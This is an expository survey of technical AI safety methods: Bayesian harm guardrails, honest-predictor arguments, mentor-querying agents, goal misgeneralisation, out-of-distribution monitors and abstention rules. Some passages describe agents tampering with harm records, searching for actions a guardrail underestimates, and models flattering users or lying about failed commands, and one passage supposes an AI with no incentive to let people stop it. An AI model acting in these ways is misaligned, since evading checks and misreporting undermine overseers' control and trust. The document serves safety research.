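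Some uncertainty can survive a lot of observation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a human takes an action that is best for two different goals, the robot can remain uncertain which goal is the true one, however rational the human is. For example, a guest who wants only tea will reach for the tea, while one who likes tea and coffee equally is equally likely to reach for either. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to the two kinds of guest, seeing one reach for tea raises its probability of "only tea" to only two thirds. If two goals always make exactly the same actions best, watching such choices will never tell them apart.

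Russell's last reply was that a small error in the prior may not matter much. He argued that if the robot maximises a utility function that is 0.1% different from the true one, people should still get at least 99.9% of the achievable utility, probably far more than they would get on their own. This is roughly right if the two functions differ by at most 0.1% of their range on every outcome, since the loss is then at most 0.2%. The conclusion doesn't follow if 0.1% is an average over familiar outcomes. As with learned rewards, the robot may then choose a rare outcome on which the two functions differ completely, and by that point it no longer has any incentive to let people stop it.

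## Blocking actions whose estimated probability of harm is too high

A guardrail is a separate program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those that look too dangerous. This is the same allow-or-block decision as before, but the actions that matter most are often ones that nobody has tried, so nobody knows their true risk.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study how a guardrail could bound the true risk without knowing it. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence equally well, where one member's theory is correct but nobody knows which. The committee's average estimate of harm can be far too low if the correct member is in the minority, but the highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's.

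Real theories don't all fit equally well, so the guardrail weights each one by its posterior, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. Suppose three theories of how a chemical plant works remain, and an agent proposes to restart a pump:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm from restarting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 30% | 2% | 0.006 |
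| C | 10% | 40% | 0.040 |

The average chance of harm is 5.2%, so a guardrail that limits the average to 10% allows the restart, even though the risk is 40% if C is the true theory. A guardrail that blocks any action whose risk is above 10% under some plausible theory would block the restart. Developers don't need to write down a definition of harm to use such a guardrail, but they need a process that supplies data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

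### The bounds for independent and dependent data

The simpler result is for observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If the true theory has a positive prior, and no two theories make identical predictions, the true theory's posterior converges to 1. From some point on, it is therefore more probable than any rival. Let the guardrail pick the theory c with the largest product of posterior and harm probability h, which is C in the example. Then

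P(truth) · h(c) ≥ P(c) · h(c) ≥ P(truth) · h(truth).

The first step holds because the truth now has the highest posterior, and the second because c has the largest product. Dividing by P(truth) shows that h(c) is at least h(truth), so the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action. But the theorem doesn't specify when the truth will come to have the highest posterior, so developers can't tell from it whether the guarantee already holds.

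An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data aren't independent, and the true theory's posterior may never approach 1. It is unlikely to fall very far, however. Let w be the true theory's current posterior, w_j the posterior of theory j, and P_j(z) the probability that theory j gives to the next observation z. When z comes from the true distribution P*, Bayes' rule gives

average of new 1/w = Σ_z P*(z) · [Σ_j w_j P_j(z)] / [w · P*(z)] ≤ 1/w.

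The P*(z) terms cancel, leaving 1/w times a weighted average of total probabilities, none of which exceeds 1. So 1/w never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a positive supermartingale has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. For example, a gambler who plays fair games and can't borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20. Likewise, the true theory's posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below a twentieth of its prior.

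The guardrail can therefore keep a list of plausible theories and use the highest harm estimate on it. It ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including it. In the pump example, α = 0.05 keeps theory C, while α = 0.2 drops it and lowers the highest estimate to 2%. If

α < δ · (prior of the true theory),

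then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list forever. The highest estimate is then never below the true risk, for any action at any time.

With 1,024 equally likely theories and a 5% allowed chance of failure, the cutoff α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Richer sets of theories need much smaller cutoffs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a theory's prior should shrink exponentially with the length of its description. If the prior halves with every bit, a true theory of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, needs a cutoff below about 4 × 10⁻³². A cutoff that small keeps almost every theory on the list until the evidence against it is overwhelming.

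The limit on how far the true theory's posterior falls can't be made much tighter. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a 5% chance, a rival theory gives it 100%, and both predict fair coin flips from then on. If that observation occurs and the true theory has a small prior, its posterior falls to about a twentieth of the prior and stays there.

Developers don't know the true theory's prior, because they don't know which theory is true. For a given cutoff, the chance of failure is at most α divided by that prior. If the prior is a tenth of what the developers allowed for, the upper limit on the chance of failure rises from 5% to 50%. If the prior is zero, there is no such limit.

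### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds thus assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those the guardrail considers. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen when this assumption fails. A forecaster sees flips of a fair coin but considers only two theories, such as a 60% or a 40% chance of heads. Each head favours the first theory and each tail favours the second, so the balance of evidence keeps shifting between them. The forecaster keeps switching from being almost certain of one theory to being almost certain of the other, however many flips it sees.

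With independent data, the posterior concentrates on whichever theories predict the data best, but these may be badly wrong about harm. Suppose one use of a machine in 1,000 causes a disaster, and an unrelated light comes on half the time. One theory has the correct probability for the light but puts the risk of disaster at one in a million. The other has the correct risk of disaster but gives the light a 60% chance of coming on. The first theory's error lowers its log-likelihood by an average of about 0.006 per use, and the second's by 0.020, so more data favour the first theory even though it underestimates the risk of disaster a thousandfold.

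Taking the highest estimate doesn't help here, because the guardrail only has estimates from the theories it considers. Carey's robot with the sign error failed for the same reason, since it assigned zero probability to the risky action being harmful.

Even with a complete set of theories, the guardrail can make mistakes if an agent can tamper with the records of harm. The theory that a signal means "harm occurred" makes the same predictions as the theory that it means "harm was recorded" as long as the recording works, so data can't distinguish them. After successful tampering, the data fit the second theory better. But with a small enough cutoff, the guardrail is probably still considering both theories before that happens. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

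### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine, or bandit, with ten arms. Each arm has a known ten-bit string, and the machine has a hidden one. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both strings have a 1, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden strings as equally likely and updates its posterior exactly.

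The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, but the bandit explodes if a reward exceeds about 4.1, the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with several limits on the risk per pull.

| Guardrail | What happened |
|---|---|
| True risk, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
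| Average over theories | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Highest risk, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, because it rejected almost everything |
| Highest risk, α near 1 | Few refusals and frequent deaths |
| Largest product of posterior and risk | About as cautious as α near 0 |

Intermediate cutoffs performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The guardrail with perfect knowledge still allowed many deaths because it limited the risk of each pull separately, and an agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

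The set-up also shows how restrictive the theoretical guarantee is. Before the first pull, all 1,024 theories are on the list. An arm with three 1s could have an average reward of 3, which would give it a 13% chance of causing an explosion. With a 10% limit, the strict guardrail therefore allows only arms with at most two 1s, or about 5% of arms. In 57% of episodes no arm qualifies, so the episode ends without a pull. Averaging over the theories would initially allow 38% of arms.

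Loosening the cutoff again risks underestimating harm. With 1,024 theories, the theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values, the highest estimate still exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, loose cutoffs usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guardrail that looks cautious on average can therefore still underestimate the risk of the actions it is meant to block.

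### A predictor trained without goals

The bandit problem involved only 1,024 theories, so a computer could calculate the posterior exactly. An exact calculation is impossible for theories about the whole world, so a neural network has to approximate the posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) asks whether such a network might develop goals of its own and approve harmful actions to achieve them. In the paper's design, called Scientist AI, developers train a network to estimate the probability that a statement is true and can then use the network as a guardrail.

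The training data separate facts from claims. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website said so, and the network has to estimate the probability that the claim is true. The training loss is lowest when every estimate equals the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. Training never rewards the network for the effects its answers have on the world.

In this paper, an "honest" predictor means one that is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Such a predictor can still be wrong if its data, prior or computing power is inadequate.

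The paper's accuracy argument assumes that, with enough training, the network's estimates get arbitrarily close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries it receives in use. The network would then rarely give an estimate near 0% or 100% when the posterior isn't. At one setting, for example, the network fails if its estimate is above 95% where the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% where the posterior is above 10%. Either failure requires an error of more than 5 percentage points, which convergence makes rare. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the convergence assumption, which no experiment supports yet. The overconfidence of today's post-trained models doesn't refute the assumption, because their developers trained them on other objectives.

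### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The safety argument covers networks that haven't yet converged. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of a specified harm by α or more, compared with giving no answer. Here α is a limit on risk, not the plausibility cutoff above. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a second limit, A, over the whole deployment.

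Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Wherever training ends up, the predictor lies in some band, so

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

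If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The paper acknowledges that the theorem follows from the limit on C by simple algebra. The important question is whether R and C are small in practice.

The argument that R is small starts from harms that require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards this tiny set, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

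The theorem doesn't require independent errors, and the paper presents the 1% only as an illustration. But R is tiny only if the errors don't have a common cause. If 1% of the predictors in a band fail to recognise slow emotional manipulation, they could misjudge all 10,000 replies for that reason, and R would then be at least 1%. Such shared errors are likely, because a neural network applies what it has learned from one case to similar ones. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors line up with the ways predictors of similar loss commonly differ.

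The guardrail's rule may also make dangerous predictors more common. The rule measures how much giving an answer raises the estimated risk, so an uninformed predictor that gives 50% with or without the answer shows no increase. If developers used the same rule to approve a chatbot's replies, this predictor would approve all of them. The appendix argues that starting near 50% makes dangerous predictors rarer, but that reasoning applies to a rule that requires the estimated risk itself to be low.

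Researchers could test the claim that R is small by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it, since a search can't cover all possible predictors.

### Honest mistakes and the posterior as a yardstick

The safety theorem excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It must exclude them because it relies on coordinated errors being rare. A single wrong estimate can allow a disastrous action without any coordination, and such errors may not be rare. The paper therefore considers harms that require either many errors or very large ones.

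The theorem also measures harm using the posterior instead of the true probabilities. Training on a fixed dataset can only aim at the posterior for that dataset, and more computing power can bring the network closer to it without new data. The usual problem of generalising from training to use thus becomes an optimisation problem. However, the theorem doesn't account for errors in the posterior itself. Suppose two common chemicals have a 50% chance of exploding when mixed, but nothing in the data suggests this and the posterior gives 0.1%. A predictor that reports 0.1% is honest, and the explosion counts as a 0.1% risk in the theorem.

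The guarantee against hidden goals doesn't require accurate probabilities, which removes part of the calibration problem. A predictor can be badly calibrated without being dangerous, as long as its errors don't combine to produce the specified harm. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the posterior's probabilities match real frequencies, and how often approved actions cause harm depends on that match.

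It also leaves open whether the guardrail's limit is strict enough. The paper has to assume that even the exact posterior, used behind the guardrail, keeps the total increase in risk below A. The limit on each answer doesn't guarantee this. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.005, and the increases add up, a risk of 0.01% becomes about 1.5%.

Realizability also remains an assumption. Bengio and colleagues defend it by allowing theories written as computer programs of any length, so that every known scientific model has a positive prior. But long theories then have the tiny priors that made the 2024 cutoff so small. Like the second guardrail in the bandit experiment, the new guardrail averages over theories instead of using that cutoff, so the 2024 bound doesn't apply to it. A theory with a posterior of 1% that predicts harm with certainty adds only one percentage point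 to the average.

### Approximate posteriors and agents that search for errors

Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation as an open problem in their 2024 paper. Some errors would be easy to allow for. If each theory's harm estimate is off by at most 2 percentage points, developers can lower the limit on risk by 2 points. If the network always gives the true theory at least a thousandth of its exact posterior, they can divide the plausibility cutoff by 1,000, from 0.00005 to 0.00000005. Both changes lead to more refusals.

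No adjustment helps if the network misses the true theory. In their 2025 research plan, Bengio and colleagues compare searching for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can guess where the next peak is from those already found, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it at least doesn't miss a known one. For smaller errors, they propose confidence intervals around the harm estimates, with stricter limits where the intervals are wide. These intervals rely on future cases resembling past ones, but an agent may propose actions unlike any in the data.

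An agent can also search for actions that the guardrail misjudges. With an exact posterior, this helps it little, because the 2024 bound for dependent data covers every action at once, so the agent can at most pick actions just under the limit. A network that is accurate on nearly all queries doesn't give the same protection. As with learned rewards, an agent that keeps trying can find one of the rare descriptions of a harmful plan whose risk the network underestimates. The 2026 convergence assumption concerns the queries that the network receives in use, so it would have to hold for the descriptions such an agent chooses, but that paper puts adversarial queries outside its scope.

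The 2025 plan describes a related problem in which an optimiser exploits an overconfident model and finds "false treasures", plans that are valuable only according to the model. Averaging over theories helps when the treasure is false under some plausible theory, but it doesn't correct errors the network makes in computing the average. The plan also proposes rejecting queries that look like attacks and spending extra computing power on suspicious cases, and it requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

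That last requirement has drawn criticism. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block all harmful prompts, and that a guardrail as capable as the AI it guards would make that AI redundant. The second point is weaker if the guardrail only estimates probabilities, because people still need another system to carry out tasks. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component to combine with independent verification and operational controls.

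Another limit applies even to a guardrail with unlimited computing power. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a program can block exactly the forbidden outputs only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The bandit's strict guardrail also blocked safe arms along with dangerous ones, but because it had too little evidence to tell them apart. The theorem doesn't determine how often a real guardrail would make mistakes.

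Guardrail tests in 2026 mostly examine ordinary trained classifiers, which estimate risk without an explicit posterior over theories. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4 flagged only three of six openly destructive actions. The six included deleting all the files on a computer and sending a database to an outside server. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The paper attributes the misses to the classifier's training, which focused on harmful text rather than harmful actions.

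## Asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations

A guardrail needs an estimate of harm for every action, and in a new situation that estimate may be badly wrong. An agent could instead ask someone what to do whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that under certain conditions such an agent becomes nearly as safe as the person it asks, while asking less and less often. The proof relies on the assumption that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, rather than on confidence scores.

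### Surviving every round

In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation x, described by n numbers. It either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding one in round t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all the rounds is the product

μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's product, so an agent with a reckless mentor can have low regret and still be unsafe.

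Small risks add up over many rounds, so Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, whereas most learning theory requires this only of average regret per round. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

The agent never observes μ_t, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer elsewhere, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

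| μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′) | ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

With L = 0.1, for example, copying what the mentor did in a situation 0.05 away adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

### A mentor too complicated to learn from

Local generalisation alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

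In their construction, each situation is a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, while the other is safe at the edges but slightly risky in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, you can't infer which action is perfectly safe in one section from which was perfectly safe in the section before.

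With a million rounds, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections. It can only guess in those sections, so it is wrong in about 45% of all rounds. A wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025%, so over 450,000 mistakes the agent's chance of survival falls to about one in 77,000. If there were a million sections instead, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would survive at least 61% of the time.

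The mentor in this example follows no simple pattern, since the safe action in each section is arbitrary. The positive theorem excludes such mentors by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is learnable in the standard sense. One sufficient condition is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "open the valve above a certain pressure" have a VC dimension of 1, while the class in this example has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections. The situations must also not be too concentrated, meaning that their density relative to a uniform distribution stays below some limit 1/σ.

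### The rule for asking

The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class. In a few randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes. These weights resemble a posterior, but they don't need to be calibrated.

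The agent also keeps a list of unfamiliar situations in which it asked, with the mentor's answers. Before acting, it finds the nearest situation on the list in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that situation is more than a distance r away, or if there is none, the agent asks. Otherwise it acts, and by local generalisation a mistake adds at most L · r to the risk. Hence

regret ≤ L · r · (number of mistakes).

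Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance rule limits the cost of each.

Suppose a boiler's pressure runs from 0 to 1, and its pipe bursts if the valve is shut when the pressure is above 0.6. A cautious mentor opens the valve above 0.5. The agent uses r = 0.05, and its list contains "shut" at 0.30 and 0.47 and "open" at 0.80. The pressure is now 0.62, and the agent has drawn a policy that wrongly proposes "shut". The nearest "shut" on the list is 0.15 away, which is more than r, so the agent asks. Since the mentor never answers "shut" above 0.5, the agent never leaves the valve shut above 0.55 by its own choice, however much weight the wrong policies have.

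The local generalisation assumption holds here because of the mentor's safety margin. "Shut" is dangerous only at pressures at least 0.1 away from any at which the mentor would choose it, so L = 10 satisfies the assumption. A mentor who opened the valve at exactly 0.6 would be equally safe, but no value of L would work, and the agent might leave the valve shut at 0.64.

As T grows, the algorithm uses a smaller r, which makes mistakes less harmful but requires more questions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks a question falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)). With one feature, halving the regret bound takes 8 times as many rounds, and halving the bound on questions takes 64 times as many.

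### When the distance misses what matters

Now suppose some pipes are cracked and burst at a pressure of 0.3. The mentor inspects the pipe and opens the valve in time, but the agent's distance measure includes only the pressure. When a cracked pipe is at 0.45, the nearest "shut" on the list is 0.02 away, so the agent treats the situation as familiar and keeps the valve shut, and the pipe bursts. If the description included a number that is 1 for cracked pipes and 0 for sound ones, the distance would be at least 1 and the agent would ask for help.

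In a medical example from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance measure based on size in millimetres would violate the assumption, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs correct distances to the situations on its list, but it doesn't need to know how the measure works or the value of L.

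A small error in the distances has a limited effect at first. If the measure understates distances by at most e, each mistake adds at most L · (r + e) to the regret. But the bound on the number of mistakes keeps growing with T, so for a fixed e the guarantee that total regret approaches zero no longer holds. The error in the cracked pipe example is worse because it is as large as the distance itself.

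The agent is somewhat better protected than the Bayesian guardrail against a wrong set of hypotheses. If the mentor's policy isn't in the class, the agent may keep making mistakes, but the distance rule still limits the harm from each one. A guardrail that gives the true theory zero probability has no such limit. Like the guardrail, the agent doesn't need a written definition of harm, because its guarantee holds for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalisation.

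The new assumption is harder to test than calibration, which developers can check by comparing forecasts with outcomes, at least for events that aren't too rare. To estimate L, they would have to know how dangerous the mentor's action from one situation would be in another, and the agent never sees those probabilities. Without knowing L, an agent can't calculate how safe it is after a given number of rounds. Some assumption is unavoidable, because if every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes at all, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even with a learnable class.

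### Actions that can't be undone

The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. In practice, an agent's actions affect which situations it meets later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to a reward of 0 forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which action leads to Heaven. Some definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as successful, because it does as well as anyone could from there.

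The 2025 paper instead compares the total reward of an agent and a mentor who start in the same place and then go their own ways. Local generalisation now applies to what happens next: borrowing the mentor's action from a nearby state may change the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance. The paper proves that an agent with a guarantee against catastrophe also does well here, because

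loss of reward ≤ (T + 1) · bound on total regret in the catastrophe model.

The factor of T + 1 reflects how long the agent may have to remain in a bad state. The regret bound falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is just enough to make the average loss per round approach zero. With one feature and 10,000 rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is 0.1 and the loss is about 1,000 out of a possible 10,000. The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls at the same rate. Earlier guarantees of this kind for agents with a mentor assumed a finite number of states, so that an agent could eventually ask about each one.

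The result holds for any suitable method of predicting the mentor's actions. The algorithm converts that method into one that learns only from occasional answers, and then adds the distance rule. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

A mentor may also be unavailable. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a theorem by Liaw and Plaut (2026) for an agent that can fall back on a safe but unrewarding action. The agent tries its usual policy in situations close to those it was trained on, and gradually extends it to more distant ones unless the results are bad. The theorem requires that rewards don't drop suddenly with distance from the training situations and that situations are drawn independently from one distribution.

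### Agents that have learned the wrong goal

The theorems assume that the agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation. Goal misgeneralisation is a hard test of this assumption. It occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training. When it was somewhere else, the trained agent jumped over it and ran to the right-hand wall.

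In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, what move to make next. They tested several methods for deciding when to ask, running each on 1,000 levels. In five of them, the agent asked when its probabilities over its own actions looked uncertain. Two others used Deep-SVDD, a detector of unusual inputs, on either the screen image or the agent's internal representation of it.

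Every method did better than getting no help. But the five uncertainty measures did clearly worse than asking for help at random equally often, and the detectors only about matched it. The agent rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers to decide when to ask for help, using the test levels themselves, which a real developer couldn't do. Both far outperformed the other methods. The controller that saw the screen asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The controller that saw only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the representation doesn't include the coin, which had never mattered separately from the wall during training. A distance based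 on that representation wouldn't reflect the coin, just as the distance in the boiler example didn't reflect the crack.

Plaut also reports a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks. It compared methods by their average return for a given rate of asking. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The two best methods were simple:

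- **MaxProb** asks when the probability of the agent's favourite action falls below a threshold.
- **Heuristic** asks with the same small probability at every step.

The heuristic works because an agent that misses the coin stays in the level longer. If it has a 0.5% chance of asking at each step, the chance that it has asked at least once is 22% after 50 steps and 92% after 500. The extra time helps only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, most of the extra steps would never happen.

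MaxProb is a confidence threshold, so here an imperfect probability was more useful than an elaborate measure of familiarity. It may have done better than in the 2024 study because the rules changed, since an agent that asks late can still recover if the mentor takes over completely.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, testing 23 methods in 19 environments, including simulated robot tasks. Again, no method was consistently best, and all fell far short of the best possible policies for asking for help.

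### Measuring familiarity in language models

The theorems' rates become useless when a situation has many features. Covering a line with points 0.1 apart takes about 10 questions, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes about 10 billion. Under the 2025 bound, halving the share of rounds with a question takes 16 times as many rounds when there is one feature and about 4 million times as many when there are ten. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers. Real conversations may fill only a small part of that space, so the requirement could be much lower, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

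The length of the policy list is another obstacle. With one feature and a million rounds, the 2024 algorithm may need up to 410,000 policies for a class with VC dimension 1 and up to 170 billion for a class with VC dimension 2.

Simpler measures of distance have had modest success on language models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on about 85,000 conversations that excluded certain kinds of failure, then tested them on seven of those kinds, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed software commands. The classifiers caught 39% of the failures on average, at a threshold that rarely flagged familiar, safe conversations.

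Adding two measures of unfamiliarity raised the share of failures the monitor caught to 45%. The measures were the distance between the model's internal representation of a conversation and those of the training conversations, and how low a probability the model assigned to the text. Using a classifier 20 times the size helped less. Unfamiliar conversations can also be harmless, so the benchmark includes safe conversations translated into Swahili to measure false alarms.

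Language models can also decide when to stop. In a study by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) that Plaut describes, 12 models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools. Telling the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The study didn't compare these instructions with a general reminder to be careful, so the option to quit may not explain the whole gain. This approach needs no mentor or distance measure, but it again depends on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

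## Abstaining when confidence is low

A system that can decline to answer needs a rule for when to do so. C. K. Chow published the standard one in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the system should answer when

1 − p < c.

With c = 0.05, the model should answer only if its answer is more than 95% likely to be right. This is the same as the allow-or-block decision, with a wrong answer as the harm. Chow's rule also gives the lowest possible error rate for any given share of questions answered, because the questions answered are those with the smallest chance of error.

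The rule needs the true probability. If a model reports 97% when the answer has only a 75% chance of being right, the system answers at an average loss of 0.25, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 0.05. Developers who have labelled answers can avoid this problem by trying several thresholds on held-out answers, counting the errors above each one, and using the lowest threshold that meets their target. The confidence scores then have to rank the answers well, but they don't have to match the true probabilities. If answers scored 0.99 are right only 90% of the time, developers will see this in the error counts.

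### What a new threshold can recover

Qwen3-8B, one of the models Huang and colleagues tested before and after post-training, is a useful example. The table shows their published counts only for answers with at least 95% confidence.

| Qwen3-8B | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 1,885 | 50 | 97.4% |
| After post-training | 5,140 | 1,768 | 74.4% |

If each abstention has a loss of 0.05, Chow's rule accepts all of these answers. Before post-training, accepting them gives a total loss of 50, compared with 97 for abstaining on all of them. After post-training, accepting them gives a total loss of 1,768, compared with 345 for abstaining.

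The post-trained model's confidence is still informative, since only 22% of its answers below 95% confidence were right. A developer who can tolerate errors in 30% of answers could keep the old threshold, and the model would answer 31% of all questions.

A 5% target requires a higher threshold, and the number of answers kept depends on how well the score ranks these 6,908 answers. A perfect ranking would let the developer keep all 5,140 right answers along with 270 wrong ones. If the ranking were random, about one in four of the answers kept would be wrong at any threshold, so no threshold would meet the target.

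A realistic ranking lies somewhere in between. Suppose the score has an AUROC of 0.73 on these answers. If its values for right and wrong answers formed two bell curves of equal width, the developer could keep only about 470 right answers. With the same AUROC, the developer could keep about 2,600 if the score ranked 46% of the right answers above everything else and ordered the rest at random. AUROC alone therefore doesn't determine how many right answers a new threshold can keep.

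No threshold can recover the remaining right answers, because a threshold can only split the list as ranked by the score. Separating those answers from the errors requires new information, such as a check by another model.

Even a perfect ranking can't avoid some abstention, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, points out. Let μ be the error rate over all questions, α the target, and a the share of questions answered. Errors among the answered questions can make up at most αa of all cases, and the unanswered ones can absorb at most 1 − a. So

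μ ≤ αa + (1 − a), and therefore 1 − a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

The post-trained Qwen3-8B was wrong on 62% of the questions, so it has to decline at least 60% of them to reach a 5% error rate on the rest. When answers are either right or wrong, any abstention beyond this minimum comes from imperfect ranking, apart from a margin for sampling error. Among the 6,908 confident answers, the minimum is 22%, but the ranking in the bell-curve example raises the required abstention to 93%.

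### Certifying a threshold with 500 labelled answers

An error count from a small sample can be low by luck. Conformal prediction and risk control both turn such a sample into a guarantee.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a developer has 500 multiple-choice questions with known answers and wants sets that contain the right option 90% of the time.

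1. For each question, subtract the model's probability for the right option from 1. The result is high when the model gave the right option a low probability.
2. Sort the 500 results and take the 451st smallest (0.9 × 501, rounded up). Suppose it is 0.82.
3. For a new question, keep every option with a result of at most 0.82, which means every option with a probability of at least 18%.

The proof relies on symmetry. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its result is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the right option only if the new result is among the 50 highest, which has a 50/501 chance, just under 10%.

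A system could then answer only when the set contains a single option. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all questions, including those the system declines. Suppose half of the sets contain one option and the other half contain all four. The four-option sets always include the right answer, so the single-option sets can be wrong 20% of the time and the guarantee still holds.

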